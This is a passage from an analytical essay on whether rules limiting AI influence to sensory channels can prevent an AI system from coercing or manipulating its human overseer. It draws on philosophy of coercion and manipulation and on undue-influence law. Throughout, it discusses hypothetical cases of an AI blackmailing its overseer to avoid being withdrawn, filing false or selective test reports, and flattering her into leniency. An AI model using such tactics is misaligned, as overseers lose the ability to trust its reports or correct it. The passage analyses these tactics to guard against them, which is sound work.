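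Readers asked how this differed from what people have always done to one another. Armstrong replied that people often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. They accept a quiet, rational twenty-minute chat, find raving to a large crowd dubious, and call it brainwashing to keep someone awake for twenty days and nights while repeating the same thing. He worried that an AI could achieve the effects of the dubious methods using only the ones people regard as safe. The brainwashing in his example can also be done entirely through hearing.

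One reader pressed Armstrong on whether effectiveness was the whole difference. He said it probably was not, but offered a test based on it. If an AI can convince any human of any belief under some condition, then that condition does not constrain the AI enough, and the process is unlikely to track the truth.

The important words are "any belief". A good mathematics teacher may convince nearly everyone in her class that there are infinitely many prime numbers. She could not as easily convince them that there are only twelve, so her success is some evidence about prime numbers. Suppose instead that an AI system can make the overseer believe it is safe whether or not it is. If it always does so, her belief carries no information about its safety, like a report that is right half the time. A rule that allows this does not protect her judgement, even if the system influenced her only through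 words she read.

Ordinary human liars already show that the sensory-channel rule permits too much. Armstrong's test describes an extreme case, an AI that can convince anyone of anything. Nobody has shown that an AI can do this, and one of Armstrong's readers doubted that being a computer confers any special charm. But an AI system that could convince half of all overseers of a few dangerous falsehoods would still be a serious problem, and the rule would permit everything it said to them. Armstrong noted that a condition can fail to constrain an AI without failing his test.

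### Can people simply resist?

In another discussion of boundaries, a sceptic doubted that they could stop an AI from tricking people with propaganda. A defender answered that propaganda is fundamentally different from stabbing because people can resist it. The defender allowed an exception for someone who could scan a person's brain, simulate it and work out which words would produce the desired response. Without that ability, the defender argued, controlling a person through words is like decrypting a coded message, possible in theory but not in practice.

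The comparison with encryption is misleading because a persuader learns from near misses. With good encryption, a wrong key that is almost right is as useless as any other. When a persuader's message almost works, the overseer hesitates, asks a question or softens her tone, and the next message can build on that. A persuader also doesn't need to be certain of success on any one attempt. If each of twenty attempts had an independent one-in-ten chance of winning approval, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

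Resistance is also harder in some cases than in others. An overseer may ignore flattery once she notices it. In case 4, she sees twenty accurate reports and no sign that ten failures are missing, so willpower is of little use and she needs access to the full records.

A lie is not acceptable just because the victim could have resisted it. Most people could check their change in a shop, but short-changing them is still wrong. There is still a case for making people stronger. One commenter on Lakin's safety post argued that anyone who complains of being distracted should usually become less distractible, because other people's boundaries are hard to know and a person who accepts every complaint is easy to exploit. But the commenter made an exception for someone who blows an airhorn in another person's ear. An airhorn works through the senses, so this exception already goes beyond the sensory-channel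 rule.

### Does manipulation break the decision rule?

Critch objects to influences that override a person's decision rule. A more technical defence is that manipulation may do this, and would then count as a violation.

Any response to a perception can be part of the rule. For example, suppose the overseer approves every system whose report lists no failures. A system that has failed its tests sends her a report that lists none, and she approves it. The system succeeded because her rule worked exactly as before.

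A decision rule can also account for flattery, although flattery seems more promising for this defence because it changes the overseer herself. After some weeks she no longer responds to bad news as she used to, but the change is now part of her thoughts and memories, which the rule takes as an input. A complete rule would include the fact that weeks of praise make her less critical, so it would have predicted her behaviour in both the first week and the last without assuming any direct influence from the environment. In general, whenever infiltration is zero, some decision rule describes the person perfectly, even when she is being manipulated.

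In the comments on Lakin's safety post, a discussion of viruses raised the same difficulty for cells. Many viruses enter a cell without puncturing its membrane, because the cell lets them in through its own mechanisms, as it does nutrients. The commenter who gave this example could not distinguish the two cases without mentioning what the cell prefers.

A defender could allow only certain decision rules to count as the overseer's own. Critch's framework allows this, since the modeller chooses a family of rules and measures how badly the best of them fits. If the family contained only rules that respond sensibly to evidence, an overseer who obeyed every message would fit none of them, and the error would show that something was wrong. But the same error would appear for an overseer who reasoned badly on their own. The modeller would also have to define a sensible response to evidence, which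 the rule about the senses was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Dalrymple's account of piercing

Dalrymple gives the most careful defence in a comment on Lakin's safety post. He imagines a detailed model of a person that follows the physics, and a simpler one that contains only the person's perceptions, thoughts and actions, with the usual arrows between them. Piercing the boundary means making the simple model predict worse than it otherwise would have, compared with the best model that has the same parts but allows extra arrows across the boundary.

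An overseer whose coffee contains a sedative reads about ten failed tests and doesn't object. The simple model, which treats her as alert, predicts that she will. Adding an arrow from the coffee to her thoughts would correct the prediction, so the sedative pierces the boundary. The account probably also covers the device that forces a yes every time, which scored zero on Critch's formula, because Dalrymple compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

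Another commenter had asked about seven actions, and Dalrymple answered for each:

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Speaking, so that someone is distracted | Probably not |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
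| Giving someone food that they would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not |
| Showing them the advertisement oneself | Maybe |

Dalrymple explained that speech doesn't normally pierce the boundary, because it uses information flow that the simple model already includes. Sounds would pierce it if they caused damage, or if they fell outside the conditions under which the simple model works, as certain extreme stimuli might. The same reasoning would cover the flashing light that triggers a seizure, which is an improvement on the rule about the senses.

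The rule does not cover cases 2 to 5. People have always threatened, lied, left things out and flattered, and a reasonable model of an ordinary person predicts that these methods often work, so an overseer who gives in to them is behaving as the model predicts. Dalrymple's account might exclude flattery far more skilful than any human's, but only because it would be unfamiliar. An explanation far clearer than any human's might be just as unfamiliar, and few people would want to prohibit that.

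Dalrymple made much the same criticism himself. He called advertising a weak point of the boundaries idea, said its familiar forms are already quite bad, and said that protecting people from psychological harm, including extremely powerful persuasion, would need additional criteria. One option he suggested was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Less capable AI systems, kept in isolation, would inspect each proposed action and reject any that carried a meaningful message. This ban would stop the honest report in case 6 as well as the lies. He also suggested a criterion for deception, which would require a model of what people believe about the world. He conceded that such a model would not be entirely accurate, and asked for more proposals.

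## What makes influence coercive or manipulative, if not its route?

Dalrymple asked for criteria that would protect people from harmful persuasion as well as from intrusion. Philosophers have proposed many, mostly with human influencers in mind. A distinction drawn by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz helps to sort them. Coercion, he wrote, interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation). In case 2, the threat means the overseer can no longer both withdraw the AI system and keep her data private. In case 3, the false report leaves her options unchanged but misleads her about which to choose.

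### Nozick's conditions for coercion

Most recent work on coercion starts from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick left out physical force, such as pushing or imprisoning someone, and considered only coercion that works through the victim's own will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his conditions in simplified form. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
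2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

In case 2, P is the system, Q is the overseer and A is withdrawing the system from service. If the overseer keeps the system in service because she fears what it would publish, all six conditions hold. They would not all hold if the system had truthfully told her that a hospital's appointment software would fail without it. That message would be a warning, because the failure would result from her decision and not from anything the system did in response.

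Conditions 5 and 6 mean that an unsuccessful threat is not coercion. In Kiener's example, a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. On Nozick's account, nobody has coerced him. Critics find it odd that coercion should depend so much on the victim, since whether someone defies a threat may depend only on their mood that day. Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes. He focuses instead on the coercer's power to enforce a decision on someone else. The critics' approach is more practical for a rule about AI systems, because engineers want to prevent the threat in case 2 even if this particular overseer would have ignored it.

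### Threats, offers and the baseline

An offer can also meet all six conditions. If the system promises to do the overseer's paperwork for as long as it stays in service, withdrawing the system becomes less attractive, and she may keep it for that reason. Threats and offers also share the same form, in which one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. Both a robber and a company that sells an expensive lifesaving drug could say "Your money or your life", the robber as a threat and the company as an offer.

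The usual way to separate threats from offers is to compare the proposal with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. Refusing a threat would leave her worse off than the baseline, and refusing an offer would not. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets do not normally get shot. A travel agent who withholds a holiday until the customer pays is making an offer, because the customer would not normally get the holiday without paying.

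Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He knew that the two can differ. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what anyone owes the slave, and most people would call it a threat.

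*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which what usually happens seems to be the better baseline. A drug supplier who has always charged an addict $20 a dose now demands that the addict perform a disagreeable task as well. If the supplier morally should provide no drugs at all, then by that standard the addict loses nothing, yet Nozick regarded the proposal as a threat.

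To cover both cases, he chose whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would rather not be beaten, and the addict would rather pay only $20. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should count only when the two baselines differ. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if they always counted, much ordinary business would count as coercion. Customers would prefer free electricity, so a company that cut off people who never paid would be coercing them.

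Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) bases its test on what others owe the person. A proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. This test explains the difference between two bosses Kiener discusses, one who tells an employee to sleep with him or lose her job and one who tells her to do her work or lose her job. Both threaten dismissal, but only the employee who refuses sex has a right not to be fired for refusing.

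Law enforcement is a difficulty for this test. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be entitled to shoot, yet the order still seems coercive, though justified. A defender can reply that the threatened act need only be of a kind that would normally wrong someone. Joel Feinberg avoided moral standards and measured how much pressure the victim felt. His account awkwardly implies that the threat of a pat on the back could coerce someone who is terrified of being patted.

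Judging an AI system's proposals against what usually happens would reward persistent wrongdoing. Suppose a system has been reading its overseer's private messages every day and proposes to stop if she approves its next request. This is an offer by that baseline, but a threat on Wertheimer's view. David Zimmerman described a related case in which an employer offers starvation wages to someone on an island after preventing anyone from building a boat. He argued that we should compare the offer with the situation the worker would have been in without that interference. An AI system that quietly disabled the overseer's other tools and then offered its help would be doing much the same as the employer.

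In case 2, the two baselines agree, because systems do not normally publish their overseers' private data and should not. Whether the overseer has a reasonable alternative is harder to say. If the data are an old shopping list, she can refuse. If they are her medical records, refusing could harm her badly, but keeping a dangerous system in service might harm other people more. On Wertheimer's view, as Kiener explains it, coercion also requires that the victim be morally entitled to give in. For example, people may damage a car to save an arm, but may not kill someone to save their flowers. If the AI system could injure thousands, the overseer may have no right to put them at risk to protect her records, and the threat would then not count as coercion.

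That result is sensible for judging how far to blame her, but poor for judging whether the system behaved properly. Wertheimer could partly accept this, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* he allowed several baselines and let the choice depend on the claim at issue. Other theorists go further and doubt that a single concept of coercion can be used to judge consent, blame and interference.

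### Why a threatened person can reason perfectly well

Suppose the overseer in case 2 rates the harm of publication at 100 and the harm of keeping the system in service at 30, on any scale she likes. She thinks there is an even chance that the system will carry out its threat if she refuses, and no chance if she gives in. The expected harm is then 50 if she refuses and 30 if she gives in, so she gives in. Her reasoning need not contain any mistake. Mark Fowler's definition of coercion reflects this point. He argued that when people say a coercer leaves the victim "no choice", they mean that defying the coercer would be contrary to practical reason.

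A test that excludes only influences that bypass or damage the overseer's reasoning would therefore allow the threat. The definition of fair persuasion, taken literally, would also allow it, since the threat gives her a true and relevant reason that she can weigh. The problem is that the system created that reason itself by threatening to harm her. A rule could exclude reasons that the influencer creates, but ordinary offers create reasons too, so the rule would still need a baseline to separate threats from offers.

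Harry Frankfurt held that a coercive threat arouses a desire so powerful that the victim acts on it whether or not she thinks complying is reasonable. Such panic does happen, and a test for damaged reasoning would detect it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few theorists besides Frankfurt think coercion requires it, and a blackmailer may well prefer a calm victim who can work out what is at stake.

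In *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015), Stephen White gives another reason not to rely on the victim's state of mind. He warns that saying a coercer substitutes his will for the victim's, so that her choice is not free, risks being a tautology if the main reason for calling the choice unfree is that someone coerced her. He thinks a coercer makes the victim responsible for what the coercer will do, a burden she often should not have to bear. This account also covers some threats to do otherwise permissible things, as in emotional blackmail. Wertheimer's test handles these threats less easily.

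### Bypassing reason or damaging it

Many people define manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's rational deliberation. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as films portray it, which makes a whole audience go out and buy a drink. Real subliminal advertising is probably much weaker, but if it worked that way, people would readily call it manipulation.

Taken literally, the definition leaves out most of what people call manipulation. Tonya deliberates when Irving makes her feel guilty or nags her, and the overseer deliberates about the false report in case 3. Widening the definition to include every influence that is not itself a reason would also bring in vivid pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and appeals to imagine how it would feel to be in someone else's place. A defender can answer that fitting emotions are part of good reasoning. But then someone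 has to say which emotions fit, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is close to the question the definition was meant to settle.

On more recent versions of this view, manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. In a detailed 2025 account, Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The manipulator needs the target's ability to reason and exploits it. Case 4 fits this description well, because the system's report works only if the overseer infers from twenty passes that the record is clean.

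Moti Gorin doubts that manipulation must damage reasoning. He defines it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that this need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. On this definition, even a good argument can be manipulative. Suppose an AI system tries a hundred arguments on a computer model of its overseer, looking only for the one most likely to keep the system in service. The highest-scoring argument happens to be sound. The overseer checks every step and rightly accepts it, but the system would have sent her a fallacy if one had scored higher.

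One could reply that this overseer was lucky, not manipulated. Renzo's definition seems to support the reply, because the system did not intend her reasoning to fall short. A point in favor of Gorin's view is that she would be unwise to rely on a source that gives her sound arguments only by accident. The disagreement matters in practice because a check on the message's text would find nothing wrong, and only someone who knew how the system had chosen the argument could object.

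### Trickery

The trickery account treats manipulation as a wider form of deception. A liar causes a false belief, and a manipulator may also cause a misplaced desire or emotion. In the best-known version of the account, Robert Noggle (1996) argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms or ideals, and that manipulative action is the attempt to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Including attention makes the account useful for case 4, where every sentence is true but the report directs attention to the passes.

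Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example. He gives Othello false beliefs, and also suspicion and jealousy that nothing in his wife's conduct warrants.

Supporters disagree about whose ideals matter. For Noggle, the influencer must regard the resulting belief or emotion as faulty. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this view "influencer-centered" and considers it the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. Jason Hanna and others hold that the belief or emotion must actually be faulty. The two views can differ in a variant of case 4 where the system leaves out the ten failures because it sincerely but wrongly considers them irrelevant. On Noggle's view it has not manipulated anyone, but on the rival view it may have. Noggle's verdict seems fairer to someone who makes an honest mistake, but it depends on what an AI system regards as faulty,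 which nobody can determine just by reading its messages.

The usual objection to the trickery account is that some manipulation involves no trick. A teenager who asks for a new phone thirty times has not told his parents anything false, and any exasperation they feel is appropriate. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that such pressure works by inducing a different kind of mistake. The parents give in against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. He therefore defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes, including both false beliefs and weak-willed choices.

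Pressure may not always work this way. Some parents may calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. They have then made no mistake by their own standards, yet their son's campaign looks just as manipulative. Noggle could answer that the son was only driving a hard bargain, but then whether the campaign counts as manipulation would depend on how his parents reasoned and not on anything he did.

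### Pressure short of coercion

Nagging is easiest to explain for those who define manipulation as a kind of pressure. In their view, fair persuasion applies no pressure, coercion applies so much that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist, and manipulation lies in between. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

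Lying and misdirection are the obvious counterexamples. The false report in case 3 puts no pressure on the overseer. Most supporters accept this and hold only that pressure is sufficient for manipulation. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas and defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target. His definition covers far more cases than either half alone, but it does not explain what lying and nagging have in common that would make both manipulation.

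Rudinow also described a case that is difficult for any theory that defines manipulation by the target's state of mind. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in this way. The man seems to have manipulated the psychiatrist too, although she has no false belief and has not acted irrationally. Similarly, an AI system might fool a junior reviewer whose signature, under company rules, prevents the overseer from withdrawing the system. Examining only the overseer's reasoning would reveal nothing wrong.

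### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The definition fits misdirection well, as it does the choice to describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate. Of the cases listed, it fits case 4 best, because the overseer can inspect every sentence of the report and still not see that anything is missing.

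Open guilt-tripping is the main counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A father who wants his daughter home for the holiday reminds her of all he has done for her. She knows exactly what he is doing, and she may still come. Radim Belohrad replied that the manipulator hides his intention, and Gregory Whitfield replied that the manipulator must at least be able to deny it plausibly. These replies fit Iago, who poses as a friend, but the father could hardly deny what he wants, and neither could a teenager who nags for a phone. A defender might insist that neither of them is really manipulating anyone, but this departs from how people ordinarily use the word.

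El-Sayed and colleagues show that people who study AI have not settled whether manipulation must be covert. They quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum when they introduce manipulation, and note in passing that Michael Klenk has found counterexamples to the covertness requirement. Their own definition of manipulative AI outputs omits covertness and requires that an output exploit cognitive biases or misrepresent information in a way likely to degrade the user's decision-making.

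Whether manipulation must be hidden also affects whether a warning can prevent it. Suppose the system in case 5 began every session by announcing that it would praise the overseer because praise makes reviewers more lenient. Its influence would no longer be hidden, so under the 2019 definition it would no longer be manipulation. If the overseer became more lenient anyway, most people would still think something had gone wrong.

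### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own 2022 account drops the requirement that manipulators hide anything or aim to mislead. On his view, a manipulator uses a method of influence while disregarding whether it reveals reasons for the target to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. The father may sincerely want his daughter's company and conceal nothing, but he manipulates her because he chose guilt for its effect and paid no attention to whether it showed her a good reason to come. Unlike Noggle's version of trickery, this account does not depend on what the influencer regards as faulty. It therefore extends naturally to software that tests different notifications and keeps those that get the most clicks, though whether AI systems have aims at all is a separate question.

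The account has to stretch the word "disregard" to cover deliberate lying, since a skilled liar pays close attention to which reasons come to light so that he can hide some of them. It also seems to count dressing well for a job interview as manipulation, because few candidates do so with the interviewer's reasons in mind. Klenk could reply that this is manipulation, but trivial and harmless. Shlomo Cohen takes a similar view in a 2025 book, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad, because it also smooths over everyday awkwardness between people. But then showing that a message is manipulative would no longer be enough to show that anything is wrong with it.

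### Verdicts on cases 2 to 6

The table gives a plausible reading of what each account implies. A "yes" means that the influence counts as manipulation.

| Case | Bypassing, taken literally | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Threat | No | No | No, it is coercion | No | Unclear |
| 3. False report | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Misleading selection | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
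| 5. Weeks of flattery | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| 6. Honest report | No | No | No | No | Depends |

No account of manipulation clearly condemns the threat in case 2, so a test for manipulation needs an account of coercion beside it.

Three accounts rule out the selective report in case 4, but their verdicts would differ if the case changed slightly. Suppose the system added a footnote saying that the report omits some tests. The overseer could then easily find out what it had done, so the influence would hardly be hidden. But if the system expected her to skip the footnote and believe the record was clean, it would still be tricking her. Or suppose she had asked for a single page, and the system filled it with passes because they came first in the file. It would not have tried to mislead her, so Noggle would not object. Klenk would, since the system never considered whether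 those twenty results gave her a good reason to keep it in service.

The accounts differ most on flattery. If every compliment in case 5 is true, the overseer's warmth towards the system is not an inappropriate emotion, so on the trickery account, whether the system manipulated her depends on whether that warmth leads her into a mistake. If she comes to believe that the system is safe because she likes it, her belief rests on a bad reason. If she knows that she ought to look harder but cannot bring herself to, she is making the weak-willed mistake that Noggle described in 2025. If she inspects the system as strictly as ever, she has made no mistake, and the system at most tried to manipulate her.

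On the pressure account, there would be little wrong with the first week of compliments. By the tenth week, criticism may seem ungrateful to her, much as refusing the drug seemed awkward to the doctor's patient. But she may also have become more aware of the flattery, since a habit of praise is easier to notice than a single compliment. The influence could therefore become more manipulative on the pressure account and less so on an account based on awareness. Only Klenk's account implies that the flattery was wrong from the start, assuming the system chose compliments for their effect. It would imply the same about a good deal of ordinary friendliness.

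Even the honest report in case 6 is not entirely clear of the charge of manipulation. If the system sent it only because honest reports win the most approvals, and would have lied if lies had won more, then the system failed to track reasons in Gorin's sense and was careless in Klenk's. The overseer still received what she needed, so it would be strange to forbid the report, but it would be sensible to worry that the next one may be dishonest.

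### The standard that the theories need

Calling a belief faulty, an emotion unsuitable or a choice mistaken requires a standard for how people ought to believe, feel and choose. Theories based on tracking reasons also require one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can properly evaluate these theories until they specify which notion of reason manipulation interferes with, such as objective, subjective, moral or prudential.

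For beliefs about test results, probability theory looks like an obvious candidate. In case 4 the system passed thirty tests, failed ten and reported twenty of the passes. Suppose that a safe system passes each test with a probability of 0.95 and an unsafe one with a probability of 0.75, and that the results are independent of one another. The overseer starts by thinking that the two kinds of system are equally likely. How confident she should be after reading the report depends on what she takes the twenty passes to be:

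| What the overseer assumes or knows | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| The twenty tests are a random sample | About 99% |
| The system reports twenty passes whenever it has that many | About 50% |
| The full record is thirty passes and ten failures | About 0.01% |

In the first row, each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.75, so twenty passes raise them to about 113 to 1. In the second, the report gives her almost no evidence, because even an unsafe system would nearly always pass at least twenty of forty tests. In the third, the thirty passes raise the odds, but each failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.25, or one fifth, so they fall to roughly 1 to 8,000.

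All three answers follow from the same rules, but those rules do not determine what a sensible overseer would assume about a source she has worked with for months. If she should have expected selective reporting, the system exploited an error that was partly her own, but if she was entitled to assume a fair sample, it misled a careful reader. A program that screened messages for manipulation would have to settle this for every kind of message and reader.

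There isn't even a formula to start from when judging how strong an emotion should be, such as how fond an overseer should be of a system that has been good company for ten weeks, or how guilty a daughter should feel for missing a family holiday. People who know her and her father might agree on an answer, but they would reach it by drawing on a lot of knowledge about families and these two people.

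The pressure and hidden-influence accounts need less of this. An investigator could ask the overseer whether she had noticed what the system was doing, or how hard she would have found it to refuse. But both accounts still require a judgement about how much pressure or concealment is too much. Hidden influence is influence a person could not "easily" notice, and what counts as easy depends on how alert people ought to be.

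Whoever sets the standard also gains power over other people's decisions. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected that they had inferred manipulation from choices they themselves thought irrational, and that this showed contempt for shoppers poorer than they were. Similarly, if an overseer approved a system that her employer disliked, the employer could claim that the system must have manipulated her, citing only her decision as proof.

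## How does the law test for undue influence?

Judges have to decide whether to cancel a gift or reject a will even though philosophers have not agreed on a standard for good reasoning. English judges have done so for over two centuries without a precise definition of undue influence. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dealt with eight disputes in which wives had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls wrote that influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise because people acquire and use influence in too many different ways.

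Judges can decide very little from that formula alone. They rely mainly on the circumstances, such as the relationship between the two people and whether the transaction made sense.

### Led but not driven

The classic statement of the law comes from Hall v Hall, an 1868 dispute over a will that a man's wife had allegedly pressured him into making. He was undoubtedly sane, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, but the jury found against the will.

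The judge, Sir James Wilde, had told the jury that many influences on a will are legitimate, including appeals to affection, to gratitude for past services and to pity for someone who may end up poor. Pressure is not legitimate if it can "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment", even when nobody uses or threatens force. His examples included nagging that the person lacks the courage to resist, and orders obeyed for the sake of peace and quiet. He said a person making a will "may be led but not driven". The Court of Appeal still relied on this direction in *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024).

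Wilde's test allows emotional appeals and explains what is wrong with nagging, both of which are difficult for the philosophical theories of manipulation. But a successful lie convinces the judgment, so the test is little help with the false report in case 3. The law mostly deals with lies separately, as fraud.

### When the other side has to explain

English law recognises two ways of proving undue influence. In cases of "actual" undue influence, the person complaining proves that someone put improper pressure on them. In cases of "presumed" undue influence, they prove certain facts about the relationship and the transaction, and the court infers undue influence unless the other side can explain the transaction.

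The leading case on the second kind is *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave the sisterhood her property. She later left and asked for the property back. Lord Justice Lindley found no proof that anyone had put pressure on her beyond the influence that came with their position in the sisterhood. He still thought she had made the gifts under a pressure she could not resist while it lasted. The judges also considered whether she had waited too long to complain.

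Lindley explained that influence of this kind is often impossible to prove, so courts had required the recipient to prove that they had not used it. Etridge sets out the modern version, which has two requirements:

1. The complainant placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained some ascendancy over them.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.

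Once the complainant has proved both requirements, the other party has to produce evidence that the decision was freely made. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law takes the influence for granted, and the complainant needs to prove only the second requirement. Lord Nicholls defended that requirement by arguing that, without it, the law would presume that a child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence.

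The presumption can defeat a gift even when the recipient applied no pressure, as in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002). Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, depended on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, who shopped for him and brought him meals. He gave her £297,005, nearly 92% of the money he could readily draw on, and cashing in the investments left him facing a tax bill of almost £50,000. The trial judge found that the gift was Pritler's own idea and that Osborn had put no pressure on him. The Court of Appeal accepted this but still cancelled the gift. Nobody had told Pritler how much he was giving away or what it would cost him in tax, so Osborn could not show that he had given the matter "full, free and informed thought".

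The same reasoning suits case 5, in which an AI system flatters its overseer for weeks. It would be enough to show that she had come to trust the system and then made a surprising decision in its favour, without having to prove which compliment went too far or that her affection was excessive. A decision to keep the system would need explaining if it had failed ten tests, but not if it had passed them all.

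The presumption does not apply to wills, where undue influence means coercion and the person alleging it has to prove it. Where it does apply, the presumption shifts only the duty to produce evidence, so it helps most when the other side is the one who would know what happened. The operator of an AI system is in that position if they keep its records.

### What independent advice can and cannot cure

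The most obvious way to rebut the presumption is to show that an independent, qualified person explained the transaction beforehand. Osborn's son, a former bank manager, had helped her cash in the investments, but he told the court he was acting for his mother. Pritler had no adviser, and one of the appeal judges thought this weighed very heavily against Osborn.

Advice is better at correcting a person's ignorance than at ending their dependence on someone else. As Lord Nicholls pointed out in Etridge, someone may fully understand a large gift and still make it under another person's influence. Similarly, Lord Bingham said that the minimum steps the judges set out for banks that accept a wife's home as security should virtually eliminate the risk that her husband has misled her about the facts, but only reduce the risk that he has bullied her into signing.

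This difference affects what kind of help an overseer needs. In case 4, where the system reports twenty passes and leaves out ten failures, a colleague with access to the full record could quickly correct the omission. In case 5, the overseer may already know about the failures, so she needs someone less attached to the system to make the decision, or at least share it.

An adviser also has to know the relevant facts. In Rea v Rea, Anna Rea, who was 85 when she died, had left her house to the daughter who cared for her and very little to her three sons. Neither the solicitor who took her instructions nor the doctor who assessed her mental capacity saw any sign of coercion. The trial judge gave little weight to this, partly because the solicitor did not know that the daughter still owned a flat. Similarly, a colleague who read only the twenty passes would know no more than the overseer.

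### Odorizzi and the seven signs

A Californian case gives the fullest list of circumstances that point to undue influence. On 10 June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a primary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. He signed a letter of resignation the next day. The charges were dismissed in July, but when he asked for his job back in September, the school district refused.

Odorizzi sued. He said that he had not slept for 40 hours and had just been arrested, questioned and released on bail when the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his best interests at heart and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said that if he did not resign at once, the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest. If he did resign, nobody would hear of the arrest and he could teach elsewhere.

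In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal first rejected Odorizzi's other claims. The officials' visit was not duress, because duress requires an unlawful threat and the officials had a legal duty to start dismissal proceedings. Wertheimer's theory of coercion similarly excludes threats that violate nobody's rights. Odorizzi had not alleged enough to show fraud, because he did not claim that the officials knew they were saying anything false. He also could not rely on a special relationship of trust, because an ordinary employer and employee do not have one.

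The court allowed the complaint of undue influence to go forward. It described undue influence as excessive pressure on someone vulnerable to it, and listed seven signs that usually accompany such pressure. On Odorizzi's account, all seven were present:

| Sign of excessive persuasion | What Odorizzi described |
|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | Just after his release on bail, when he had not slept for 40 hours |
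| Unusual place | His own apartment |
| Demand to finish at once | He had to resign immediately |
| Extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay | Dismissal, publicity and humiliation |
| Several persuaders against one person | The superintendent and the principal |
| No adviser on the weaker side | He mentions nobody who advised him |
| Claims that there is no time for advice | No time to consult a lawyer |

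No single sign is necessary. The court said that persuasion may count as excessive if a number of them occur together, but it did not say how many are enough. One of its examples was a woman in hospital, in a cast and in pain, who signed away her injury claim after an agent had spent two hours persuading her. The court also said that the doctrine does not cover every regretted purchase. Someone who buys a dress on impulse cannot return it just because the saleswoman used all her wiles, and a man who buys desert land expecting it to become another Palm Springs cannot undo his purchase when it doesn't.

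The judges also described how the officials could have acted properly. They could have called Odorizzi to the office during working hours a day or two later, shown him the law, mentioned resignation as an alternative, and told him to take advice and come back the next day. He would have faced the same choice between resigning and being dismissed, and he would have learned of it through the same senses. The visit was objectionable almost entirely because of how the officials conducted it.

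The court decided only that his account of the visit, if true, could justify cancelling the resignation, and it left the facts to a trial.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Undue influence is a doctrine about people. The European Union's AI Act has a rule written for machines. Article 5(1)(a) forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that meets several conditions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out. Simplified, they are:

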